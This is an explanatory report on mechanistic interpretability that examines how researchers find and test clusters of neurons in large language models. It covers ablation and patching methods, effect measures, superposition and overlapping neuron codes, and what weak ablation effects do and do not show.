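# Clusters of Neurons in Large Language Models: Why Interpretable Ones Are Hard to Find and What Weak Causal Effects Show

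## Neurons, clusters and ways to measure their effects

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Training sets its billions of numerical parameters, and nobody decides in advance what any of them is for. Interpretability researchers try to work out afterwards what the parts do. One approach is to look for groups of neurons, small numerical units inside the network, that together do something a person can understand, such as making a verb agree with its subject or closing a bracket. Researchers usually test such a group by switching it off and seeing what the model gets wrong.

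Zeroing a group of neurons often does little harm to a model's performance. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) reports the effect of zeroing neurons linked to the agent of a sentence, meaning whoever performs the action. A question-answering score fell by 9.4% in GPT-2 Small but by only 0.8% in GPT-2 Medium, a larger model of the same family. The neurons in the larger model may respond to agents without forming a unit that the model relies on. Or the larger model may spread the work over many parts, so that even a real unit has only a small effect. The 0.8% figure is consistent with both explanations. Interpreting it further requires knowing how the researchers picked the neurons, what they replaced the activations with, and which quantity they measured.

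### From tokens to neurons

A model receives text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives a vocabulary of 262,000 entries for the Gemma 4 models. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of some thousands of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to the vector and never replaces it outright. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write this running sum, known as the residual stream, as

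r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i)

Here r(i) is the vector at one token after layer i. The term a(i) comes from the layer's attention block, which moves information between tokens, and m(i) comes from its multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, which works on each token separately. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream into a score, called a logit, for each entry in the vocabulary. Entries with higher logits are more likely to come next.

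A neuron is one coordinate of the MLP block's hidden layer. Many current models use a gated design, in which every neuron has three weight vectors: a gate vector g, an input vector u and an output vector w. Let x be the residual-stream vector that enters the block, after a rescaling step. As Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, set it out for the common SwiGLU variant, the neuron's activation is

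h = Swish(g · x) × (u · x), where Swish(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z))

and the neuron adds the vector h × w to the residual stream. The dot stands for multiplying matching entries and summing them. Swish leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and squeezes negative ones into the range between about −0.28 and 0. Suppose g · x is 2 and u · x is −1.5. Swish(2) is about 1.76, so h is about −2.64, and the neuron subtracts 2.64 copies of w. Since w is fixed, h decides only how far the neuron pushes along that one direction, and which way.

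A neuron's positive and negative activations can be explained separately, and each sign is called a neuron pole. Even one pole can mix unlike cases, because h is positive both when the two dot products are positive and when they are both negative. Gerstner and Schütze examined a neuron in the last layer of the open model OLMo-7B whose output vector points towards the word "again". When both products were negative, its strongest activations often fell where "again" was a plausible next word. They found no obvious pattern when both were positive, and the top example was on the word "door".

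Qwen's model card for Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, lists 64 layers with 17,408 hidden coordinates each, for a total of 64 × 17,408 = 1,114,112 neurons. The count is simple because the model is dense, meaning that every neuron runs on every token. Many of the largest open models are instead mixtures of experts, in which a layer holds many alternative MLP blocks and sends each token to a few of them. In the June 2026 ranking that Google DeepMind reproduces, every open model listed above the dense Gemma 4 31B is a mixture of experts.

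Many neurons do not have a single meaning, which makes it harder to explain a million of them. A polysemantic neuron responds to several apparently unrelated things. In a distributed representation, a pattern over many neurons represents a concept, and each of those neurons also helps represent many others. One proposed cause of both is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. Arora and colleagues write that researchers in their field generally believe single neurons are a poor basis for analysis, a belief their own paper disputes. Whether or not that belief is right, a group of neurons may have a clear function even when its individual members do not.

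### Discovered clusters and task-selected sets

In this report, a cluster is any group of neurons that someone proposes treating as a unit. Researchers identify clusters in two ways, and the same ablation result means different things depending on which one they used.

The more common method starts with a task and selects the neurons that seem to contribute most to it. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, assembled 46 tasks in language and in formal, physical and social reasoning, scored every neuron for its estimated contribution to each task, and kept the top 0.1%. This gave a task-selected set of between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons per task, depending on the model. Any ranking has a top 0.1%, so the existence of such a set is not evidence about how the model is organised. If removing the set harms the task used to select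 it, that shows little more than that the scores were roughly right. Han and colleagues left out that comparison as trivial and tested each set on the other 45 tasks, which is a much better experiment.

The agent neurons in GPT-2 are also a task-selected set, as are the groups in *NEAT* (2025). This method starts from a named concept, uses a standard clustering algorithm to group neurons by their estimated effect on that concept, and zeroes the whole top-ranked group at once. Readers therefore can't tell from the word "cluster" alone how a paper's researchers selected the neurons.

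The other route is to look for clusters without choosing a task in advance. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) ran Llama-3.1-8B on ten million prompts, recorded which neurons had the most influence on each prediction, and linked neurons that often appeared together. They used an algorithm to split the resulting network of links into groups, and only then examined what the groups did. One cluster consists of six neurons, each in a different layer, and raises the probability of words that begin with a vowel after the article "an".

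That procedure was not designed to find a rule about "an", so the group's clear job is some evidence that the model reuses these neurons together. The search was not completely blind, however, because the researchers added about 500,000 prompts aimed at behaviours already known to depend on few neurons. The weak point of a discovered cluster is its label, which a person or another language model supplies afterwards. If ablation barely harms the labelled job, the neurons may not work as a unit, or the label may be wrong. With a task-selected set, the job is known, but the boundary is uncertain because the researcher chose the cut-off. A weak effect may then mean only that other neurons that contribute to the job rank below the cut-off.

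### What to put in place of an activation

Ablation means replacing a neuron's activation with another value and then running the rest of the model. The measured effect depends on which value is chosen. Han and colleagues use the example prompt "The keys on the table", after which the correct verb is "are", not "is". Suppose, with invented numbers, that a neuron has an activation of 3.0 on this prompt, that the logit of "are" exceeds that of "is" by 2.0, and that each unit of activation adds 0.4 to this difference.

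| Method | Value put in | Lead of "are" afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | 2.0 − 3.0 × 0.4 = 0.8 |
| Mean ablation | 1.0, the neuron's average over a body of text | 2.0 − 2.0 × 0.4 = 1.2 |
| Resample ablation | 0.2, its value on some other, randomly drawn input | 2.0 − 2.8 × 0.4 = 0.88 |
| Activation patching | −1.0, its value on "The key on the table" | 2.0 − 4.0 × 0.4 = 0.4 |

Zero ablation is the simplest method, but the neuron may rarely take the value zero. Mean ablation keeps the neuron's typical contribution and removes only what varies from input to input. Resample ablation uses a value that the neuron actually took on unrelated text, so researchers have to average over many draws. Activation patching takes the value from a near-copy of the original prompt, deliberately changed in one respect that reverses the right answer. The patch therefore removes information and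 also supplies evidence for the wrong verb. Researchers also patch in the opposite direction, copying the original activation into the run on the altered prompt to see how much of the original answer comes back. If "are" trails by 1.8 in that run, replacing the activation of −1.0 with 3.0 adds 1.6 and closes 42% of the gap between the two runs.

*Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, 2024) separates two ways that ablating a neuron can damage a model's performance. Ablation removes information that the neuron was supplying, and it can push the network into a state unlike those that ordinary text produces. Only the first kind of damage is evidence about what the neuron does. The paper describes switching off a random half of the attention neurons in Mistral 7B, which are a different kind of unit from the MLP neurons discussed here. Ablating the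 same neurons reduced the share of next tokens that the model predicted correctly from 60% to 50% with mean ablation and to 26% when the replacement values came from random tokens.

The measured effects of MLP neurons also vary with the method. Han and colleagues took the top 0.1% of neurons for each physical-reasoning task in Qwen2.5-32B and measured how much intervening on them reduced accuracy on the other physical-reasoning tasks. Accuracy fell by 14.9 points with patching from the altered prompt, by 3.7 with zero ablation and by 1.8 with mean ablation. For the language neurons, the drops were 19.6, 8.5 and 6.2 points. A paper that used only mean ablation could fairly report a weak effect for neurons that look important under patching. Ablation tests whether the model needs a signal, while patching tests whether the signal can mislead it, so effect sizes from papers that use different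 methods should not be compared directly.

Patching a million neurons one at a time takes a million runs per prompt. Attribution patching replaces those runs with an estimate:

score = (activation on the original prompt − activation on the altered prompt) × gradient

The gradient is the rate at which the chosen output, here the lead of "are", changes when the activation changes slightly. One run on each prompt and one backward pass, the same calculation that training uses, give the scores of all neurons. For the neuron above, the score is (3.0 − (−1.0)) × 0.4 = 1.6, which matches the real patch because the example assumed a straight-line relation. In real networks, the relation is curved. If the slope were 0.4 above an activation of 1.0 but only 0.2 below it, the real patch would lower the lead by 2.0 × 0.4 + 2.0 × 0.2 = 1.2, and the estimate would be a third too high.

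Each score describes a change to one neuron while the others stay as they are, so the scores for a group of neurons may not add up to the effect of changing them all together. In the "an" cluster, Shilov and colleagues found that removing any single neuron did almost no damage to the prediction, while removing several could disrupt it badly. Later parts of a network may also adjust after an ablation, which researchers call self-repair. Attribution patching is a good way to find candidates, but testing a claim about a cluster requires ablating the whole cluster.

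### How large is an effect?

The lead of "are" over "is" in the example is a logit difference, meaning the logit of the right answer minus that of a chosen wrong one. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct token, so it rises as that probability falls. Accuracy is how often the model's preferred answer is correct. All three are reasonable measures, but they can give completely different results for the same intervention.

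Suppose the model chooses between only two verbs. An ablation cuts the logit difference between them from 3.0 to 1.0 on one prompt and from 0.1 to −0.1 on another.

| | Fall in logit difference | Rise in loss | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First prompt | 2.0 | 0.26 | none |
| Second prompt | 0.2 | 0.10 | right to wrong |

One ablation can change the logit difference ten times as much as another and still have no effect on accuracy, if only the smaller change reverses the model's preference. Accuracy will therefore understate the damage on a benchmark with many easy items and exaggerate it on one where the model has many weak preferences. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) reports that ablating neurons linked to syntax lowered accuracy by about 3% on BLiMP, a test of whether a model prefers grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones. That figure alone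 doesn't show whether the model's preferences barely changed or became much weaker without reversing.

To avoid this problem, Shilov and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary before and after the ablation and is zero when nothing has changed. Removing the six "an" neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99 on prompts ending in "an", and the probability of the model's first choice changed by 0.42 on average, from a starting average of 0.57. Another of their clusters, a pair of neurons in one late layer, suppresses the word "fraction" and related words. In their example, the model's first choice is "fractions" both before and after the ablation, but its probability rises from 0.21 to 0.74. A count of correct answers would not detect this change. Because KL divergence records any change, it cannot by itself show that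 the ablation harms the cluster's supposed job more than others (specificity) or does more harm than ablating a comparable group of neurons (a matched control).

The measured effect depends as much on the choice of text as on the formula. The ablation raises loss by 0.26 on the first prompt above. Suppose choices of that kind make up one token in a thousand of ordinary prose. If the ablation affects nothing else, average loss over that prose rises by 0.00026, which is easy to mistake for no effect. A cluster used for a narrow task will nearly always look unimportant on general text, even if the model cannot do that task without it.

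## Why clusters of neurons are hard to find

Every measurement described so far starts with an already chosen group of neurons. Choosing the group is hard because many neurons respond to more than one concept, whereas neurons dedicated to a single concept would be active together and quiet the rest of the time. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, recount examples from ResNet50, an image classifier. One of its neurons responds to lipstick and to wild boars, and another to clock faces, combination locks and tall ground-walking birds. Researchers have proposed several explanations for such neurons, and clean clusters could exist under only some of them.

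### Concepts need not line up with neurons

The activations in a layer form a vector, and the same vector can be written in many coordinate systems. Solinsky and Pakhomov imagine a network that encodes "noun" as (1, 0, 0), "singular" as (0, 1, 0) and "animal" as (0, 0, 1). A second network could encode the same concepts as (0.5, −3, 2), (1.5, 7, 4) and (6, −2.5, 1) and still produce identical outputs. This change of basis multiplies the activations by an invertible matrix M and the weights that read them by M⁻¹. The two matrices cancel as long as the network applies no nonlinear function between them. Each coordinate represents one concept in the first network but mixes all three in the second.

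A nonlinearity removes most of this freedom. Suppose a layer has two neurons with the ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. It turns an input of (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating the input by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating that back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). The same problem arises with the gated neurons of current models, since each computes its activation from its own two dot products. Such a layer has a privileged basis, meaning that the architecture singles out the neurons' own coordinates. The remaining changes that preserve the model's output are fairly trivial, such as reordering the neurons or flipping the signs of a gated neuron's input vector u and output vector w together. Because the signs can be flipped, it is an accident of training which pole of a gated neuron counts as positive.

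The residual stream has no comparable operation that acts on each coordinate separately. Apart from details of the rescaling steps, the model would compute the same outputs if the whole stream were rotated and the weights that read from and write to it were adjusted to match. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, concludes that it makes no sense to call the coordinates of such a space neurons.

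Training can still make particular coordinates stand out. Adam, a common training algorithm, scales the update to each parameter by running averages of that parameter's own gradients, so the choice of coordinates affects training even where the architecture gives them no special role. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) attributes the extremely large activations in a few coordinates of transformers' hidden states to this scaling. Computing the averages in a rotated basis almost eliminated them. *S2D* (2026) cites evidence that rotating the basis removes these outliers without hurting performance. A residual-stream coordinate that stands out may therefore reflect Adam more than the model's concepts.

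A privileged basis makes it possible for single MLP neurons to carry single concepts, but doesn't guarantee it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the simplest case of misalignment. Two features, meaning properties of the input that the network represents, start out on one neuron each. If the pair of feature directions is rotated by 45 degrees, no information is lost, but both neurons become polysemantic because each now responds to both features. Together, the two neurons still carry both features and nothing else, so a cluster of exactly that pair would be a good unit. Looking for groups would be the right response if misalignment were the whole problem.

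### More features than dimensions

Superposition is a more serious problem for clusters, because it can leave no group of neurons with a set of features to itself. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed how it can arise in a network small enough to understand completely. The input is a list x of n feature values. Each value is zero with probability S and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into m dimensions, with m smaller than n, and then tries to reconstruct it:

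h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column Wᵢ of the matrix W is the direction that stands for feature i, Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped, and b is a list of adjustable offsets. Training minimises the squared error, with each feature weighted by its importance Iᵢ:

L = Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

Without the ReLU, the loss behaves roughly like a sum of two parts:

Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

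The first part falls when the network represents more features. The second, called interference, rises when their directions overlap, since reading one feature then picks up traces of another. In the linear network, the benefit of representing an extra feature never exceeds the interference it adds, so training keeps only the m most important features. The ReLU changes this by removing some of the interference. When a single feature is on at full strength, each interference term becomes Iⱼ ReLU(Wᵢ · Wⱼ + bⱼ)². If the offset bⱼ is zero, this term is zero whenever the two directions point away from each other.

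Elhage and colleagues trained the network to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, it stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon.

Shi and colleagues work through the case of three features in two dimensions, which is easier to check by hand. The directions are 120 degrees apart, at (0, 1), (−0.87, −0.5) and (0.87, −0.5), so the dot product of any two is −0.5. The offsets are zero.

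| Features that are on | Hidden vector | Readout before ReLU | Readout after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (0, 1) | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
| First and second | (−0.87, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| All three | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

When only one feature is on, it is recovered exactly. When two are on, each is recovered at half strength, and when all three are on, the result is the same as when none are. These errors matter less when features rarely coincide, so sharing is worthwhile for rare features. Suppose each feature is either fully on or off, independently of the others. If each is on 5% of the time, the triangle's expected squared error is about 0.004, compared with 0.05 for storing two features perfectly and always answering zero for the third. If each is on half the time, the triangle does slightly worse, at 0.56 against 0.50.

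Both coordinates in this example respond to more than one feature. The first responds to two of the three features, with opposite signs, and the second responds to all three. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) measures the fraction of a dimension that each feature gets. Here each feature gets two thirds of a dimension, which adds up to the two dimensions available.

Features that share neurons can overlap less in a wider layer. Shi and colleagues give a lower limit of √((n − m) / (m(n − 1))) for the largest overlap among n directions of equal length in m dimensions. For three directions in two dimensions, the limit is 0.5, which the triangle meets. If a layer of Qwen3.6-27B, which has 17,408 neurons, represented ten times as many features, the limit would be only about 0.007. But small overlaps add up when many features are active at once, so a low limit doesn't mean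 that a real layer could use all those features without interference.

It is still a hypothesis that large language models represent features in superposition. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear which of their findings in toy networks carry over to real ones. The toy experiment starts with a list of features, but nobody has such a list for a language model. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out that the field lacks a satisfactory definition of a feature. They also leave open whether superposition is a true description of networks or just a useful way to think about them. Finding a polysemantic neuron doesn't settle whether a network uses superposition, because the rotated pair of neurons above is polysemantic even though there are enough dimensions for every feature.

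### Polysemantic neurons without a shortage

*What Causes Polysemanticity?*, by Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues, offers an alternative, or at least additional, explanation in which neurons become polysemantic by chance while other neurons are unused. Weights are random before training, so for each feature, some neuron happens to respond slightly more than the others. Training strengthens that response. If training also penalises activity, that neuron ends up representing the whole feature and the others stop responding to it. If the same neuron happens to respond most strongly to both "dogs" and "airplanes", it can end up representing both.

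With n features and m neurons, two given features have the same strongest neuron with probability 1/m. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features, so about n²/2m such accidents are expected. *Incidental polysemanticity*, a preliminary report of the same work, explains that if the two features push the neuron in the same direction, they interfere, and at least one of them stops being represented by that neuron. If they push in opposite directions, the ReLU at the output separates them perfectly, so both can stay. Half the collisions are of this harmless kind, which results in roughly n²/4m polysemantic neurons. With 1,000 features and 10,000 neurons, that is about 25. Reducing it to one would take about 250,000 neurons, far more than one per feature.

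These polysemantic neurons would do little to hinder a search for clusters. Each has one feature on its positive pole and another on its negative pole, so a researcher who treats the poles separately recovers both. Real neurons may be messier, and the toy setup favors the theory by showing the network only one feature at a time. A reader of the preliminary report predicted that polysemantic neurons would become much rarer, or perhaps disappear, if features sometimes appeared together. The authors replied that unrelated features seldom coincide in practice, but agreed that the point needed testing. They also concede that the activity penalty in their model is uncommon in practice.

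Some neurons may only look polysemantic. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) argues that standard measures do not distinguish a neuron that combines unrelated concepts from one that responds to a word with several meanings, such as "bank". The second kind of neuron has a single function, so it is a mistake to count it as polysemantic.

Shi and colleagues list rotation, chance and a shortage of dimensions (superposition) among the competing explanations, and write that nobody has measured how much each contributes in a trained model. These proportions matter for clusters because only superposition implies that the groups themselves overlap. Rotation within a small group leaves that group intact, and the chance collisions described above disappear once the poles are separated.

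### Neurons that belong to several groups

A search for clusters can fail because the clusters overlap, even in a network with no noise or interference. For example, a network might have four neurons and six features, with each feature activating a different pair of neurons. Only one feature is active at a time, and all six are equally frequent.

| Active feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
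|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| E | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A later neuron can read any feature exactly. To read A, it computes ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1), where h₁ and h₂ are the activations of neurons 1 and 2. The result is 1 when A is active and 0 when any of the other five features is active instead, so neurons 1 and 2 together represent A.

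Correlations between neurons don't reveal that pair. Each neuron is on for three of the six features, so its mean is 1/2 and its variance is 1/4. Any two neurons are on together for exactly one feature, which is 1/6 of the time. Their covariance is 1/6 − 1/2 × 1/2 = −1/12, and dividing by the variance gives a correlation of −1/3. All six pairs of neurons have this same correlation, so an algorithm that groups neurons by correlation can't distinguish one pair from another. The correlation is also negative, which wrongly suggests that neurons that jointly represent a feature don't belong together.

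Knowing in advance that the groups are pairs would help only a little. Four neurons can be split into two separate pairs in three ways, and each split matches only two of the six features. For instance, splitting 1 and 2 from 3 and 4 captures A and F but separates the paired neurons for the other four features. More generally, if each neuron can belong to only one cluster, m neurons can form at most m clusters, so some features will have no cluster of their own whenever there are more features than neurons.

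The six distinct patterns of activity still contain the information. A method that uses whole patterns and allows a neuron to belong to several of them could recover all six features. Sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to rebuild a model's activations from a few patterns at a time, are designed to do roughly this.

Trained networks sometimes learn codes of this kind. Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the hidden layer of their toy model, which gave it real neurons, and trained it with ten features and five neurons. When features were present at least half the time, each neuron carried one feature. When they were present at most 4% of the time, each of the ten features corresponded to one of the ten possible pairs of neurons. This was the best result from 1,000 training runs, although Elhage and colleagues write that typical runs often looked similar. Shi and colleagues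 describe a larger network, studied by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, that had 50 neurons and had to apply a ReLU separately to each of its input features. When trained on squared error, it handled only half the features. When trained on the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large errors more heavily, it learned a shared code in which each feature used 5 to 7 neurons and each neuron was used by 10 to 12 features. When the researchers moved one feature's pattern onto another feature's neurons, the strongest output switched to the second feature in every pair they tested. By this causal test, the overlapping groups were real units, and because they shared neurons, no division into separate clusters could have found them all.

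*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea that concepts are spread across shared units to work by Hinton and others in 1986. The evidence from language models is less direct. For each class in a data set, *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) selected the 30% of GPT-2's neurons with the highest activations, then compared the sets. The sets for positive and negative film reviews overlapped by more than 60%, well above the roughly 30% expected from two random sets of that size. Concepts spread across shared neurons would produce this overlap, but it could also arise if most of the selected neurons had nothing to do with sentiment. Both classes consist of film reviews, and some neurons may be very active on any text.

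### The size of the search and the choices it requires

Llama-3.1-8B, the model in which Shilov and colleagues found the six neurons for "an", has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons each, or 458,752 in total. They form 458,752 × 458,751 / 2 pairs, about 105 billion. Storing one four-byte correlation for each pair takes about 420 gigabytes, which is inconvenient but feasible. Counting the two poles of each neuron separately multiplies the number of pairs by four. Larger groups are too numerous to check one by one, since there are about 1.3 × 10³¹ possible sets of six. Every practical method therefore builds groups from pairs or some other summary, so it can miss whatever the summary leaves out, and it would miss everything in the four-neuron network.

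Comparing so many pairs also produces false leads. A one-in-a-million coincidence should turn up about 105,000 times among 105 billion pairs. A strong correlation between two neurons is therefore weak evidence on its own, and researchers need to confirm it on text they did not use in the search.

Searching one layer at a time leaves fewer pairs of neurons to compare, but it covers only about 3% of the pairs in Llama-3.1-8B. It would miss every link between the six "an" neurons, which are all in different layers. Sharkey and colleagues cite work suggesting that representations in language models may span several layers, and they argue that neither neurons nor layers are natural places to divide a network. However, searching across layers makes correlations harder to interpret. Two neurons may be active together because they share a function, or because the earlier one supplies the later one's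 input.

A researcher also has to decide what makes two neurons similar. They may be active on the same tokens, push the output towards the same words, or matter for the same predictions, and these criteria need not agree. Even the simplest criterion, activity on the same tokens, requires deciding whether the sign of a correlation matters. Flipping the signs of a gated neuron's u and w doesn't change the model's behaviour, but it reverses the sign of that neuron's correlation with every other neuron. A method that groups neurons only when their correlation is positive can therefore give different clusters for two versions of a model that behave identically. Ignoring the sign avoids this, but it puts positively and negatively correlated neurons in the same cluster.

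The choice of text can matter just as much. In the four-neuron network, suppose that A now makes up half of the data and each of the other features a tenth. The correlations between neurons 1 and 2 and between neurons 3 and 4 rise to about +0.05, while those for the other four pairs fall to about −0.52. A clustering algorithm will now report two clear clusters, {1, 2} and {3, 4}. If B is the common feature instead, it will report {1, 3} and {2, 4}, even though the network is the same. Sharkey and colleagues describe a similar problem with sparse autoencoders. Those trained on general text usually lacked a good unit for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chat-formatted text had one.

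Most clustering methods also need a number of clusters, or a setting that controls how finely they divide the data. One cluster treats the four-neuron network as a single unit that represents everything, while four clusters just separate it into its polysemantic neurons. Two clusters are the most informative choice but still miss four features. If a researcher tries several settings and keeps the one with the most interpretable clusters, those clusters may look convincing mainly because of that selection.

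### What each obstacle predicts

If MLP neurons are a preferred basis that features tend to follow, they should be easier to describe than random directions in the same layer, and rotating the activations before clustering should give worse clusters. The comparison with random directions is essential because Bolukbasi and colleagues, in a 2021 study cited by Shi and colleagues, found coherent patterns in the inputs that most strongly activated random directions about as often as they did for trained neurons. A better test would score each description on how well it predicts activations on new text.

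Widening a layer can distinguish superposition from chance collisions. Superposition comes from a shortage of dimensions, so it should end once the layer has one for every feature, whereas chance collisions should decline slowly, with the number of polysemantic neurons halving each time the width doubles. The result is clear only if the number of features stays fixed, and a wider language model may well learn more of them. A second test is to train the same network twice from different random weights. Chance collisions should combine different features each time. Superposition should produce a more consistent pattern, because in the toy models of Elhage and colleagues the features that shared a dimension tended to be ones that never occurred together.

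If neurons belong to several groups at once, ablating a correctly identified group should harm a range of other jobs as well as its own. In the four-neuron network, zeroing neurons 1 and 2 destroys A, but it also destroys B, C, D and E, leaving only F. Methods that let a neuron belong to several groups should also find units that strict divisions miss. If ablating each cluster from a strict division harmed one job and little else, that would be evidence against heavy overlap, at least for those jobs.

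The arbitrary choices in the search are the easiest to test, because researchers can repeat the search with different text, another similarity measure and another number of clusters. A group that keeps reappearing is a better candidate for a functional unit than one that depends on a single combination of settings, which is probably a product of the method. However, in the four-neuron network, the group {1, 2} would keep reappearing in any data dominated by feature A, so the new text has to be text in which different features are common.

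## What a weak causal effect implies

A group of neurons can keep reappearing in searches even though ablating it has little effect, as with the agent neurons in GPT-2 Medium. The weak effect could mean that the group isn't a functional unit. Defenders of such groups reply that the model may spread the work over many parts.

### Two arguments from the same result

The argument against the cluster is that if a group of neurons does a job, the model depends on the group for that job, so ablating the group should harm the model's performance. Ablating this cluster hardly harmed performance, so by this argument the cluster doesn't do the job.

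The argument is valid, but its first premise can be false. For example, if someone drives to work every morning but can take the bus when the car breaks down, the car is what normally gets them there, even though getting there doesn't depend on it.

The opposing argument starts from how neural networks represent information. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, supply the first three steps, and anyone defending a weak cluster has to add the last two:

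1. Networks degrade gracefully, meaning that performance declines gradually as damage accumulates.
2. They use distributed representations, in which many concepts share the same neurons.
3. Ablating a small group therefore disturbs the wider network, and it is hard to determine what the damage did.
4. Neurons with a real function will therefore often have weak effects when a researcher ablates them alone.
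5. A weak effect is therefore no evidence against a cluster.

Much of the evidence for the first step comes from random damage. Millière and Buckner trace the idea of graceful degradation to early studies that disabled units at random. Mistral 7B shows the same pattern. Its accuracy fell by about 10 points when Pochinkov and colleagues mean-ablated half of its attention neurons, and by 49 points when they ablated 90%. But we can infer little about targeted damage from random damage. If a model used twenty particular neurons for a task, ablating a random tenth of the network would remove about two of them, while ablating the cluster that contained them would remove all twenty.

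The fourth step has a different problem because it defends the neurons but not the cluster. If a pattern across thousands of neurons performs the function, whoever proposed six of them as a cluster identified only a fragment of the unit. Defending the cluster requires an arrangement in which the whole cluster does something identifiable but removing it has little effect. Several such arrangements are possible.

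### How a real unit can have a weak effect

In the simplest case, many clusters contribute to the same result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the right verb leads the wrong one by 4.0 logits and that twenty clusters each add 0.2 logits to that lead. If the model chooses only between these two verbs, the probability of the right one is 1 / (1 + e^(−lead)).

| Clusters removed | Lead | Probability of the right verb |
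|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 98.2% |
| 1 | 3.8 | 97.8% |
| 10 | 2.0 | 88.1% |
| 20 | 0 | 50% |

Removing one cluster lowers the right verb's probability by 0.4 points, and even after removing ten, the right verb remains more likely than the wrong one. Each cluster still supplies a twentieth of the right verb's original lead. Whether a cluster is also a functional unit depends on whether it does something distinct, such as detecting a plural ending.

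Removing ten clusters lowers the logit lead exactly ten times as much as removing one, so their effects add up. The probability, however, falls by 10.1 points, about 26 times as much as when one cluster is removed, which makes the clusters seem to compensate for one another. Researchers testing for compensation should therefore measure logits, because probabilities exaggerate the effect of removing several parts from a confident prediction.

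The effects of two clusters, A and B, can also combine without adding. In the table below, the lead is again 4.0 when both clusters are working and zero when neither is. In the backup arrangement, either cluster alone produces the full lead, while in the joint arrangement there is no lead unless both are working.

| Arrangement | Fall after removing A | Fall after removing B | Fall after removing both | Lead regained by restoring only A |
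|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Backup | 0 | 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Joint | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0 |

Removing clusters one at a time misses both members of a backup pair, but it finds clusters that work only jointly. Restoring clusters one at a time to a damaged run misses the ones that work only jointly. Patching in both directions would detect all three arrangements here, which is one reason *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) recommends it.

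Mueller distinguishes two kinds of redundancy. In overdetermination, several sufficient causes operate at once, as when two children throw stones that hit a bottle at the same moment. Neither stone makes a difference, since the other would have broken the bottle anyway. In preemption, one cause acts and the other takes effect only if the first is absent. Mueller expects ablation to reveal the first cause but not its backup, but this is true only when the backup is imperfect. When the backup is perfect, as in the table, ablating either cause alone has no effect.

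Overdetermination can arise in a network when a later neuron saturates. Suppose that neuron's activation is 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), where s is the sum of its inputs minus 3. If two earlier neurons each supply 6, the activation is nearly 1.00 with both inputs, 0.95 with one and 0.05 with neither. Removing either input alone lowers the activation by about 0.05, but removing both lowers it by 0.95.

Mueller concedes that nobody had demonstrated overdetermination of this kind in a large language model, and that the effects of separate causes in networks usually add up, so each cause can be detected. The six "an" neurons in Llama-3.1-8B come close to an example, because removing any one of them has little effect. Even when Shilov and colleagues also ablated nearly all the other MLP neurons in those six layers, removing one member left the average KL divergence at only 0.06 to 0.07. But not all clusters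 are redundant. Removing one neuron from a cluster that copies earlier text raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

A cluster can also influence a later part of the model without much affecting the answer. Mueller illustrates this with a boulder that rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but would also have survived if there had been no boulder. Mueller re-examined a published circuit for continuing numbered lists in Pythia 70M, a small model. The circuit contained a learned feature for "the next item", meaning a direction that a trained tool such as a sparse autoencoder finds in the model's activations. The circuit did not show how the model computed that feature, because the original search had kept only parts that affected the final output. Mueller measured effects on the feature instead and found earlier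 features that detected particular numbers, then sequences of numbers, then increasing sequences. This single case concerns learned features rather than neurons, but a search for clusters could also miss intermediate steps if it measured only effects on the answer.

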